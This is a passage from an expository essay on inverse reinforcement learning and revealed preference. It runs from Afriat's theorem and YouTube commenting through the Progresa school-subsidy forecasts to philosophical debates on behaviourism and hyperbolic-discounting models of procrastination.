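In week 3 she instead buys five films and makes no visits, so no utility function that increases with both goods fits all three weeks. In week 2 she could have had five films for £10, but she chose one visit and four films. In week 3 she could have had one visit and four films for £9, but she chose five films. Afriat's inequalities for these two weeks are $\phi_3 \le \phi_2 - 2\lambda_2$ and $\phi_2 \le \phi_3 - \lambda_3$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2\lambda_2 - \lambda_3$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

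Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes several measures of how badly a record fails GARP. These measures matter because a single careless purchase can make a long record fail. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of observations that satisfies GARP, which is two-thirds here. Afriat's index measures how much money the inconsistency involves. The woman's index is 0.9 because her contradictions disappear if the researcher counts an alternative as affordable only when it costs less than 90 per cent of what she spent.

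Passing the test proves that a fitting utility function exists, but not that the shopper compared any bundles. Suppose that in the first two weeks she subtracted the price of a visit in pounds from five, went that many times and spent the rest of her money on films. This rule gives three visits in week 1 and one in week 2, which is the record that passed. It would have given four visits in week 3, which also passes. She could follow the rule without asking herself whether a visit was better than a film.

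### From budgets to inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell's form of IRL leads to a similar problem. The observed action in each state must be at least as good as every alternative. Once the researcher knows the transition law and the policy, each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. As with Afriat's inequalities, there are usually many solutions. According to Krishnamurthy, the main difference is that classical IRL assumes the agent maximises something, whereas a researcher using Afriat's theorem first tests whether the behaviour is consistent with maximisation.

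The two methods also differ in whether the sizes of the numbers matter. Afriat's utility function only orders bundles, so doubling or cubing every utility would leave the predicted purchases unchanged. An agent in a Markov decision process adds up rewards over time, so their sizes affect its choices. In the original gym table, lowering the reward of a workout from 2 to 1 doesn't change the order of the three rewards, but a trip is then worth $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$, so the woman stays at home. If a reward summarises choices, they have to be choices between whole courses of behaviour.

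Krishnamurthy's main application is to radar. A drone operator wants to know whether an enemy radar is adapting to his drones in order to maximise something, and if so what it will do next. The drones' manoeuvres serve as prices, and the share of time the radar gives to each drone serves as the bundle. If the record satisfies GARP, the operator can construct a utility function and use it to predict how the radar will respond to new manoeuvres. The radar's designer can make this harder by programming slightly worse responses, chosen so that the record barely satisfies Afriat's inequalities. The operator can make the same predictions whether the radar's software contains a utility function or only a table of responses.

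### Commenting on YouTube

The shopper in Afriat's theorem knows what she is choosing between, but people often don't, and finding out takes attention. In the theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims developed, an agent first decides how much attention to give and then takes the action that looks best given what she has noticed. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin showed that if people behave this way, their observed choices must satisfy two conditions. The first is that, given the circumstances in which the agent takes an action, no other action would have been better on average. The second, the counterpart of GARP for budgets, is that she couldn't have raised her total expected utility by swapping the ways she attends to different decisions.

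*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) applies this test to about 140,000 videos published between 2007 and 2015 by 25,000 channels. It treats the viewers of each of YouTube's 18 video categories as a single agent. The state is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action is the viewers' response after two days, sorted into six types by whether the video had at least 100 comments and whether its likes and dislikes were negative, neutral or positive on balance.

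Hoiles and colleagues compared the 18 categories in pairs. Ten categories, containing 90 per cent of the videos, passed the test, and the others failed by small margins. This test allows attention to have almost any cost. With the standard cost from information theory, which Sims used, only two categories passed exactly.

Hoiles and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to predict behaviour in the fifth of the data they had held back. They report 83 per cent accuracy at predicting whether a group would leave many or few comments, which is 15 of the 18 cases in their table of results. They predicted the exact type of response correctly in only five cases, all of them for popular videos. The fitted utilities did no better at forecasting comment volume than a simple rule that makes no reference to utility. Predicting many comments for popular videos and few for unpopular ones would have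 been right in 16 of the 18 cases.

The study also illustrates how passing a test can become uninformative. When the researchers dropped the condition on attention, all 18 categories passed, but the mean squared error of the predictions rose from 2.45 to 3.85.

Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. This reasonably describes the groups, but may not hold for a single viewer. Their fitted curve for comments against views implies about 76 comments on a video with 10,000 views and about 580 on one with 100,000. The more popular video has more comments in total but fewer per view. A utility function for everyone who watches gaming videos can summarise their combined behaviour even if no individual viewer has those preferences.

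### When prediction is enough

Barnes and colleagues' reward function for Google Maps is perhaps the best case for the first view. A route planner has to suggest routes that people will want to take, whether out of habit or after careful thought. It also has to handle journeys that nobody in the data has made, which a list of past trips can't do.

The inferred reward function has hundreds of millions of parameters, more than three for every trip in the data, so it is compact only compared with the number of possible journeys. No driver has that many opinions about roads, so it is difficult to read each parameter as somebody's evaluation.

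### The philosophical defence

The first view is close to what philosophers call behaviourism about preference. The modern form of behaviourism is a claim about preferences in economics, and it leaves open what preferences are outside it. Christopher Clarke argued in 2016 that "preference" in economics is a technical term. When an economist says that someone prefers tea to coffee, she means that the person would choose tea in certain circumstances where coffee was available. The same economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she likes it more.

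Johanna Thoma defended a similar position in 2021. Economists mostly have data on choices, and if preferences are patterns of choice, economists can ascribe them without having to infer anything further about the mind. They can also stay neutral between rival psychological theories and use the same model for people who deliberate carefully and people who act on impulse.

She also argued that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be attitudes people hold. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent both choices with one stable ranking, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". The woman may never have considered these combinations, and on the first morning she just thought she would like some coffee.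 A reward function in IRL is too detailed in the same way, because it assigns a number to every action in every state, including states the agent has never thought about.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics who takes preferences to be people's overall evaluations of their options, replies that people's choices are no more detailed than their attitudes. The woman has drunk coffee on one day and tea on another. An economist who has watched her for months will still be surprised when she has a sore throat and asks for tea on a quiet morning. On either view, the economist fills in most of the ranking by extrapolation. Thoma's example therefore gives good reason to doubt that people hold all these attitudes consciously, but it doesn't show that the ranking consists of choices.

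### Choices depend on beliefs

Hausman's best-known objection is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Francesco Guala gives the example of two men who choose the same pizzeria despite having different preferences. Vincent prefers it to the one across town, while Tony prefers the one across town but wrongly believes it is closed.

The problem also affects forecasts, which the first view is supposed to be good at. Suppose the woman has the rewards in the original gym table but wrongly believes that half of her trips will fail because of the bus. By the earlier calculation, she values always setting out at about −0.69, so she stays at home. An observer who assumes that she knows the timetable infers a reward of −1.8 or lower for the journey. When a neighbour tells her that the bus is reliable, she starts going every evening, but the observer's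 summary still predicts that she will stay at home.

Thoma answers that the economist should describe the options as the agent sees them. Tony wasn't choosing between two pizzerias, because he thought only one was open. The woman was choosing between the sofa and a trip that might leave her at a bus stop. Thoma proposes that the description must match the agent's beliefs and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the agent's choice. The economist then needs to know what people believe, but she still doesn't have to make any claims about what motivates them.

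Guala objects that this reintroduces the kind of psychological concept that behaviourists wanted to avoid. It also means that an observer can no longer tell what someone has chosen by watching him, since Tony and Vincent walk through the same door but choose from different options. Hausman adds that we usually work out what people believe partly from assumptions about what they want. For example, we already know Tony likes the other pizzeria better, so we conclude that he thinks it is closed.

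Another objection is that Thoma's rule already relies on preferences. The features that would change a person's choice are presumably the ones that matter to her, so an economist who lists them has learned what she cares about. This objection seems less damaging, because a defender can reply that whether a feature changes someone's choice is itself a fact about her choices, which an experimenter could discover by adding and removing the feature. The need for beliefs is harder to avoid. A defender can still define preferences as patterns of choice, but must give up Samuelson's hope that choices would be the only evidence an economist needs.

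### Outcomes that nobody gets to choose

People also have preferences between things they can't choose between. A voter may prefer one candidate, but she can choose only how to vote, not who wins. In a game, the first player's move may leave the second player to decide between two outcomes. The first player needs to know which outcome she prefers before she moves. If preferences were only patterns in actual choices, she would have no preference between the two outcomes, because she never chooses between them.

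A defender can appeal to hypothetical choices and say that the voter prefers the candidate she would pick if it were up to her. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. Saying what she would pick attributes to her a present disposition to choose in a certain way if she believed she had the option. He accepts that dispositions needn't be mental, but thinks that a disposition that depends on a belief is mental.

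This reply works against anyone who equates preferences with the choices people have made. It has less force against Clarke and Thoma, who already include hypothetical choices. They can accept that there is a disposition and still deny that economists have to describe what underlies it. However, economists need evidence about hypothetical choices. A voter's past votes help to predict her next one mainly because they are evidence of which policies and personalities she favours. An economist who makes this inference is using the voter's preferences about things that were never on a ballot.

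### Whether the explanation is empty

Hausman's remaining objection is that this view makes explanations trivial. Suppose we say that the woman stays at home because the journey has a reward of −4.70. If that number only records how often she stays at home, it can't explain why she does.

Carl Craver and Anna Alexandrova, and later Kate Vredenburgh, suggested that behaviourists could use an account of causation based on interventions. On this account, one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second. Suppose a man chooses coffee over tea, and also chooses a raffle ticket for coffee over an equally good ticket for tea. If patterns of choice can be causes, the first choice might help explain the second.

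But the first choice could change without the second. If someone jogs the man's arm as he reaches for the coffee and he ends up with the tea, he will still take the ticket for coffee, because nothing else about him has changed. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever produces them, for example by making him dislike coffee. The two choices go together because they have a common source, which a behaviourist has committed herself to saying nothing about.

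A better reply is that circumstances cause the choices. On this version, a preference is a set of facts about what a person would choose in various situations, and changing the situation changes the choice. The researcher who inferred −4.70 can therefore explain why the woman goes more often after a friend offers her a lift. This is a real explanation, and it may be all that a bus company or a gym owner wants.

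Guala has an example that this version handles less well. Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony refuses because he thinks nobody else will give, and he is sorry that there won't be a fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can describe the difference by saying that Tony would give if he expected others to and Vince wouldn't. But we can work this out from Tony's regret before either man has behaved any differently. If regret is a sign of what Tony wants, and what he wants affects what he does, we can see why his regret helps us predict what he will do. A behaviourist can note that people who express regret often change their behaviour when circumstances change, but she can't explain why.

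The woman's remark on Sunday raises the same problem. A researcher who takes the first view can include the remark in his data and check whether people who say such things go to the gym more often when someone offers them a lift. If they do, the remark improves his forecast. To explain why, he would have to say something about what produces both her remark and her evenings at home.

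## Second view: an inferred reward is a hidden cause of choices

On the second view, the woman's remark and her evenings at home both come from her wanting some things more than others. These wants combine with what she believes and what she can afford to produce her behaviour, and an inferred reward is an estimate of them. The figure of −4.70 is correct on the first view if it reproduces her choices, but on the second it could reproduce all of them and still be wrong. For example, she might not mind the journey much but think the bus won't come.

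### Why forecasts need a stable cause

The best-known argument for this view comes from economic policy forecasting. Jacob Marschak made it in 1953, and Robert Lucas made it famous in 1976. Suppose a government has cut taxes for a single year several times, and households have saved nine-tenths of the money each time. A forecaster relying on this pattern would predict that they would also save nine-tenths of a permanent cut. But households saved the money because they expected taxes to go back up. If a cut makes them richer for good, they will probably spend more of it. They want a steady standard of living in both cases, but they behave differently because the policy is different.

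Any pattern in past behaviour therefore depends partly on the policies in force at the time. To predict the effect of a new policy, a forecaster needs to know something that stays the same when the policy changes. Economists call this property *structural invariance*, and preferences are an obvious candidate for it.

However, the argument only shows that forecasters need a stable cause, and an inferred reward may not be one. A new policy could change what people want, or the estimate could be wrong. Forecasters can also manage without a hidden cause if the policy has varied enough in the past to show how behaviour varies with it. The best test of an inferred reward is whether it predicts behaviour under a policy that nobody in the data has experienced.

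### Predicting a school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began a programme called Progresa, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. Payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of a family's income. To measure the effect, the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to receive payments from 1998 and made the other 186 wait.

In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), Todd and Wolpin tried to predict the effect of the payments using only data on families who had not received any. They published the final version as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). School was free, so they couldn't study how attendance varied with tuition. They used differences in children's wages instead, because a child who goes to school gives up a wage.

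They explain the idea with a family that has one child. The parents earn $y$, and the child could earn $w$. The family's utility is the amount it spends plus, if the child goes to school, $\alpha + \varepsilon$. Here $\alpha$ is the average value that families place on schooling and $\varepsilon$ is a preference shock. School is then worth $y + \alpha + \varepsilon$ and work is worth $y + w$, so the child goes to school if

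$$\alpha + \varepsilon \ge w.$$

If the government pays $b$ for attendance, the condition becomes $\alpha + \varepsilon \ge w - b$. A subsidy therefore has the same effect as an equal fall in the child's wage. Suppose half of children attend school where they could earn 140 pesos a week, and 70 per cent attend where they could earn 100. A subsidy of 40 pesos a week should then raise attendance in the first group from 50 to 70 per cent, if families in both groups value schooling alike.

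In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child will go to school, work or stay at home. Couples consider the future consequences of these decisions, and some value schooling more than others. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model using data on landless families in the control villages, and in the treatment villages before the payments began. They then predicted what the treatment families would do once the payments started.

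For children aged 12 to 15, the model predicted attendance with the subsidy to within one percentage point of the actual figures, which were around 75 per cent for girls and 77 per cent for boys. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Its predictions for this age group without the subsidy tended to be a few points too low, so an accurate prediction with the subsidy implies that it overestimated the rise in attendance.

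Todd and Wolpin calculated the effect of the subsidy by comparing predicted attendance with actual attendance before the subsidy. The model predicted a rise of 10.1 points for girls in the treatment villages. The experiment found a rise of between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison. The model was less accurate for boys. It predicted effects about as large as those for girls, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly too small to distinguish from zero. For children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, it overestimated attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

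Even with these failures, the forecast is better evidence than a close fit to the original data would be. Todd and Wolpin chose the form of the utility function partly by checking what fitted, and with enough adjustment a bad model can fit well. But they couldn't adjust the model to fit behaviour they had left out. Todd and Wolpin (2023) also point out in *The Best of Both Worlds* that random assignment gives the two groups the same distribution of unobserved characteristics, so a large forecast error is probably due to the model rather than a difference between the groups.

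The experiment didn't show that structural models forecast better than descriptions of past behaviour, because the data offered no basis for a descriptive forecast. Todd and Wolpin mention two earlier studies that did compare them. In 1982 a firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise found that a structural model estimated from earlier data predicted departures better than a purely statistical one. Keane and Wolpin forecast the later careers of a group of young men, and their structural model did better than a descriptive one for white-collar jobs but worse for blue-collar jobs.

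### A good forecast from the wrong cause

In *Education Choices in Mexico* (2010), Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago analysed the same experiment with a different model. They included families who were receiving the payments, so they could check whether a subsidy works like an equal fall in wages. They found that it doesn't, and that for boys a peso of subsidy had about four times as much weight in the decision as a peso of wages. This may be because the value of extra money to a family depends on whether the child is at school, or because families value taking part in the programme for its own sake.

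This makes it puzzling that Todd and Wolpin's forecasts did so well. Estimates by Attanasio and colleagues suggest an explanation. In their main model, the coefficient was 0.10 on wages and about 0.43 on the grant. When they used only the control villages, the wage coefficient rose to 0.36. The comparison is rough because other estimates changed too. But if their main model is right, a researcher who used 0.36 for both wages and the grant would predict the effect of a subsidy fairly well and greatly overestimate the effect of a change in wages. Progresa's results would not reveal the error in the wage prediction, but the results of a policy that lowered children's pay would.

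The two models also differ in whose preferences they represent. Todd and Wolpin assumed that a couple makes decisions about all of its children together, while Attanasio and colleagues treated each child's decision separately. Yet Todd and Wolpin report that the two models gave similar forecasts for doubling the subsidy. A successful forecast is evidence that a model has captured something stable, but we may not be able to tell what that is.

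The supposed cause is sometimes unstable. Angelucci and Attanasio studied what families in Mexican cities bought after the programme reached them. Families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, and a model estimated from these families' purchases predicted the same, but the share rose. Angelucci and Attanasio suspected this was because the programme paid women, which gave them more say over household spending. In households headed by single women, the estimated preferences were the same before and after the payments, which supports their explanation. The estimated family preference was probably the outcome of bargaining between two people, and the policy changed the bargain. Lucas's argument therefore applies to inferred preferences too.

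### Why the Danish study is not a test

Gillingham and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning in their study of Danish car taxes. But Denmark hadn't adopted the tax rates they simulated, so there was no outcome to compare with the forecast. The study assumes that preferences are stable causes and can't count as evidence that they are.

Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests. Engineers have good reason to trust a simulated crash if earlier simulations matched what happened to real cars. Gillingham and colleagues' forecast could be tested if Denmark changed its taxes and someone compared the results with the forecast, although other changes in the economy would make the comparison harder to interpret than a randomised experiment.

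Todd and Wolpin also made forecasts that nobody could check. Nearly all children attended the early grades anyway, so Todd and Wolpin considered paying families only from sixth grade, at higher rates. They calculated that this would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter at the same cost. Their earlier success gives some reason to believe this, since the families are the same and the payment is similar. It gives less reason to trust a forecast for a very different policy, and even unlimited data on past choices would settle only some forecasts.

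Researchers with an experiment have to decide how much of it to use for estimation and how much to keep for testing. Attanasio and colleagues needed the treatment families to discover that grants and wages have different effects, so they could no longer use those families as an independent test. The economist Sebastian Galiani recommends reserving some of the experimental variation for each purpose whenever possible.

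### Are preferences like electrons?

A defender of the first view can accept all the successful forecasts and say that the inferred reward summarises a wider range of choices than we expected, with no need to believe in a hidden cause. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this would be a strange attitude in any other science. Physicists study the trails that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, but their theories are about the electrons as well as the trails. Archaeologists study broken pots to develop theories about how people lived.

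Their argument has three premises. Economists' best theories of decision-making include preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, researchers should provisionally accept that whatever their best theories require is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Economics is a normal science. They conclude that economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

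This leaves open what evidence economists should use. Someone could insist on studying only choices and still treat them as evidence of something else, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests. Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by their function. Beliefs represent the world to the agent, and preferences motivate the agent's actions. They don't expect to find a utility function written in the brain. An economic model may simplify mental states as a physical model simplifies a volcano.

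The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks hidden causes are unscientific, but it gives much less support to a particular inferred reward. A model's success is a poor reason to believe in every part of it, especially a part chosen for convenience, such as the distribution of preference shocks. Dietrich and List also accept that the best theory of choice may not involve maximising at all. Herbert Simon, for example, thought people often settle for an option that is good enough. Someone who chooses like this has aims and beliefs, but may not be maximising any reward function.

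The comparison with physics also sets a high standard. One reason to believe in electrons is that several unrelated ways of measuring their charge give the same answer. Economists used Progresa to measure how strongly money affects schooling, once through wages and once through grants, and the answers differed by a factor of four. They may eventually explain the difference with a better model, but for now they have good evidence that something motivates these families and much weaker evidence that they have measured it.

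Hausman thinks the analogy is wrong for a different reason. He thinks economists took preferences from everyday life, where they are as familiar as tables and chairs, whereas physicists discovered electrons by inventing a theory. Dietrich and List agree that preferences are real but think a sceptic needs an argument for it. If Hausman is right, we can know that the woman wants things without waiting for an economist's forecast to succeed, but we would still need evidence that −4.70 measures one of those wants.

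### Reading other people's minds

Some psychologists think that people infer what others want by a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum call *inverse planning*. An observer considers what someone might want and believe, works out how a sensible person would act in each case, and favours the explanations that make the observed behaviour most likely.

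In a 2011 experiment by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, participants watched an animated student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks. The student can see a Korean truck in the nearer space, but a building hides the other space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. A viewer would naturally conclude that he wanted a third truck, which sells Mexican food, and hoped to find it behind the building. Participants rated what the student wanted and what he had expected to find, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of an inverse-planning model. The model's ratings matched the participants' closely for what he wanted and somewhat less closely for what he had expected.

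Julian Jara-Ettinger developed the comparison in his 2019 paper *Theory of Mind as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute mental states to others. Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues had also found that young children consider how much effort each option requires when they judge what someone likes.

These experiments test how observers interpret behaviour. The student on the screen is a figure whose path the researchers drew, so he has no favourite truck for participants to be right or wrong about. Their answers could only agree or disagree with the model's. The results support the claim that people interpret behaviour as the product of wants, beliefs and sensible planning, but they don't show that behaviour is produced in this way. A neighbour who sees the woman at home every evening may conclude that she would rather be there, and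 an inverse-planning model may produce the same inference. If she isn't planning sensibly, both could be wrong, and their agreement wouldn't be evidence of what she wants.

Inverse planning might still give us some evidence about the people observed, because we rely on it every day and often predict one another's behaviour correctly. But to predict what someone will do, we only need to identify roughly what moves him to act, and we can do that without knowing what he thinks is worth doing.

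### Habits and cravings

If a preference is whatever motivates an agent's actions, habits and cravings are hard to exclude. Suppose the woman stays at home because she has done so for months. When she gets in from work, she takes off her shoes and turns on the television before she has thought of the gym. Her habit is a real cause of her choices, even though it isn't a judgement that the sofa is better, and it may last through a change in the price of membership. A researcher who understood the habit could predict behaviour that a forecast based on the −4.70 would get wrong. For example, if a friend took her to the gym every evening for two months, she might keep going after the friend moved away.

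In Mexico, Attanasio and colleagues found that the more years of school a boy had completed, the more likely he was to continue. This might only mean that boys who like school stay longer. To test whether past schooling itself had an effect, they used differences in which schools had been available a year earlier, which would have affected how much schooling a boy already had but not, they assumed, how much he liked it now. Past schooling still had a large effect, and when they left it out, the model overestimated the effect of the subsidy. They call this effect habit, but a boy with more schooling may also find the lessons easier or see more point in finishing. The model can forecast attendance whichever of these explanations is right, but only some of them involve the boy thinking that school is worthwhile.

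Cravings are harder to tell apart from evaluations because both can respond to incentives in the same way. A smoker who acts on a craving may still smoke less when the price of cigarettes rises. An economist could estimate a reward for smoking from the smoker's responses to past prices and correctly predict the response to a new tax. This forecast could pass a test as demanding as the one in Mexico.

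In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts with the same craving for a drug. One is happy to be an addict. The other hates his addiction and struggles against it, but never successfully. Because both men take the drug, an economist might infer the same reward for each. That reward would measure a real cause in both cases, but it would misrepresent what the unwilling addict thinks of taking the drug.

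The two men would probably differ in some other choices. The unwilling addict might pay for a treatment that removed his craving, while the willing one would refuse it even if it were free. A researcher could add the unwilling addict's choice of treatment to the data, which would then include one choice for the drug and one against it. Both choices have causes, so the researcher needs an account of when the man's choices go wrong to decide which one expresses his own evaluation.

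## Third view: an inferred reward is the person's own evaluation, seen through error

On the third view, a researcher who knows what errors someone tends to make can infer from his choices how he himself ranks the options. She could then conclude that the unwilling addict thinks it better not to take the drug, even though he takes it every day.

For the woman with the gym membership, the researcher must assume an error that usually keeps her at home. She may give too much weight to whatever is immediate, which would keep her at home because the journey comes now and the benefit comes later.

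### Hausman's definition of preference

Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. He uses *evaluation* to mean any ranking that influences what someone does, regardless of where it came from or how sensible it is. A preference is *comparative* because it places one option above another, whereas someone can want both tea and coffee without ranking them. It is *subjective* because it ranks the options as the person understands them.

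A *total* ranking takes account of everything that matters to the person's choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. Jill might rank some options by how much she would enjoy them, or by how much they would help her uncle. Each of these rankings is partial, and would match her total ranking only if it covered the only thing she cares about. In everyday speech we might say that a man would have preferred to stay at home but went to a funeral out of duty. In Hausman's sense he preferred to go, because his total ranking includes his sense of duty.

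A person can still form a total ranking carelessly. Jill may have overlooked something important or followed a whim, and she might change her mind if she thought for another minute. A total ranking also doesn't have to concern the person's own interests. In Hausman's example, Abigail wants the Republicans to win the Senate, although she knows the result won't affect her.

This definition supports part of the third view, since someone with a false belief, like Tony at the pizzeria, can choose an option that he ranks lower. But it hardly allows for temptation. Apart from beliefs and constraints, everything that affects a choice, including cravings, does so through the total ranking. If the woman knows her options and stays on the sofa, it seems to follow that she preferred the sofa that evening. Hausman regards the rule that preferences determine choices as an idealisation, and accepts that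 it is little help to economists who want to understand self-command. To say that she ranked the gym higher even as she stayed at home, a researcher needs a ranking that temptation can override and a model of how that happens.

### Plans that change with time

The earlier models use exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion. A plan that looks best on Sunday therefore still looks best on Monday. Psychologists have found that *hyperbolic discounting* often fits people's behaviour better. It gives a reward $d$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kd)$, which falls steeply at first and more gradually later. A larger $k$ means a more impatient person.

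Suppose the woman has the rewards in the original table, −1 for the journey and 2 for the workout, and her $k$ is 1.5. A reward has a weight of 1 if it is immediate, 0.4 if one step away and 0.25 if two steps away. On Sunday, a single trip on Monday evening is worth $-1 \times 0.4 + 2 \times 0.25 = 0.1$, so she plans to go. On Monday the same trip is worth $-1 + 2 \times 0.4 = -0.2$, so she stays at home.

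Her own rewards can therefore explain both her remark and her behaviour. The observer who assumed exponential discounting at 0.9 had to conclude that the journey had a reward of −1.8 or lower. If he knows that $k$ is 1.5 and believes that she sincerely planned to go, he can conclude that the reward is between −1.25 and −0.8.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent who can pay 1 for a gym membership, then endure 16 of exercise for a benefit of 30. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ in advance, so she buys the membership. Exercising is then worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so she doesn't exercise. They point out that it is unclear which policy is best for such an agent, because her ranking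 of policies depends on when she makes it. They also prove that the behaviour of an agent who doesn't discount exponentially generally reveals too little about her rewards to determine the optimal policy.

### Inferring wants, beliefs and impatience together

An observer rarely knows someone's $k$ in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer it together with what the person wants and believes. Their agent follows the softmax rule, with expected utility in place of $Q$. The expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, for an agent looking $d$ steps ahead, is

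$$EU(s,a,d) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + E\left[\,EU(s',a',d+1)\,\right],$$

where $U$ is her undiscounted utility and $a'$ is the action she expects to take next.

Agents differ in how they predict $a'$. A *naive* agent expects her future self to weigh rewards as she weighs them now, from a distance. A *sophisticated* agent knows that her future self will treat that moment as the present, so she predicts $a'$ with $d$ set back to zero. Both give in to temptations they can't avoid, but the sophisticated agent can foresee this and may take precautions. If an agent doesn't know which state she is in, the model averages over her beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule as she observes more.

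The researcher then considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, level of impatience and amount of random noise. Some are naive, some are sophisticated and some don't discount at all. The researcher updates the probability of each agent from the observed actions, as in Bayesian IRL, but is now uncertain about the person's beliefs and biases as well as her rewards.

Evans and colleagues try this on people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She could have gone to a branch closer to where she started if she had wanted a doughnut all along. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

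Under the model, it is plausible either that Alice acts very randomly or that she is naive about temptation. If she is naive, her walk is evidence that she prefers the café, even though she chose a doughnut, because otherwise she wouldn't have set off for the café. She can't prefer it by a great deal, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

If the model allows for Beth's ignorance, it has more explanations to consider. Her longer route also goes past a noodle shop. If the shop was closed, she may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. The model can't tell this apart from a deliberate detour after seeing only one walk, so it assigns some probability to both. More walks would help, especially ones where she already knew which shops were open.

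In another example, an agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and makes Beth's detour to the café once. Using a model without hyperbolic discounting, a researcher would infer that he prefers doughnuts and treat the detour as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, and this rises if the researcher's prior gives less weight to large amounts of noise.

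### Checking the model against human judgement

There is no way to check the true preferences of a figure in a diagram, so Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human volunteers. In the first experiment, 120 people each saw a figure go to the café twice and then take one of the two walks. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, people saw no earlier visits and wrote their own explanations. Their top three kinds of explanation for each walk were the same as the model's. In both sets, false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation, which explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

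The third experiment used the three walks with two visits to the doughnut shop. Of the 50 participants, 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the café, but the reported margin of error, seven points either way, includes an even split. Evans and colleagues compare this figure with the model's 59 per cent, although the first is the share of people who reached that conclusion and the second is the probability the model assigns to it. The result is good evidence that many people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what he prefers, but weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the café.

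As with the student looking for a food truck, agreement between the method and human observers can't establish that either is right about anyone's preferences. Evans and colleagues recognise this and say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work. Still, the method used a regular pattern of error to infer a preference that the person's most frequent choice contradicts, which is what the third view requires.

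### The procrastinator

Jacob Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case in which an observer who ignores this kind of error infers a badly wrong reward. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, at a cost of 1, or wait at no cost. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, less a tiny penalty that grows with each day she has waited. The observer knows the cost and wants to infer $R$. Alice waits eight days and does the task on the ninth.

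An agent who doesn't discount and makes no errors would never do this. If $R$ is greater than 1, she should work on the first day and avoid the penalty. If it is less than 1, she should never work.

A hyperbolic discounter might do exactly what Alice does. Suppose that $k$ is 1, $R$ is 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after she works. Working today is worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$. Working tomorrow, seen from today, is worth $-1/2 + 2.5/3$, or about 0.33, and the tiny penalty barely changes this. So she waits, expecting to work tomorrow. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off. Working is still worth 0.25 and giving up is worth nothing, so she works.

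Steinhardt and Evans applied two models to Alice's behaviour. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited for six days, it assigned a very high probability to $R$ being less than the cost of the work, meaning that she didn't care enough about the task for it to be worth doing. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting as well as noise, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

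This is a modest success, since the better model helped the researcher avoid a false conclusion but didn't show how much she cared. A researcher who judged models by how well they predict could also easily miss the difference between the two. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work will predict 99 per cent of her actions.

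Waiting for a convenient day can also explain why someone works near a deadline, even if she doesn't discount hyperbolically. Suppose she doesn't discount at all, and the net benefit of doing the task is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 each morning. On the first of nine days, she should work only if the benefit is above about 0.84, because a better day will probably come. She should accept less as the days run out, so her chance of working, if she hasn't already, rises from 16 per cent on the first day to 50 per cent on the eighth and 100 per cent on the ninth. About 7 per cent of such people would finish on the last day without having procrastinated.

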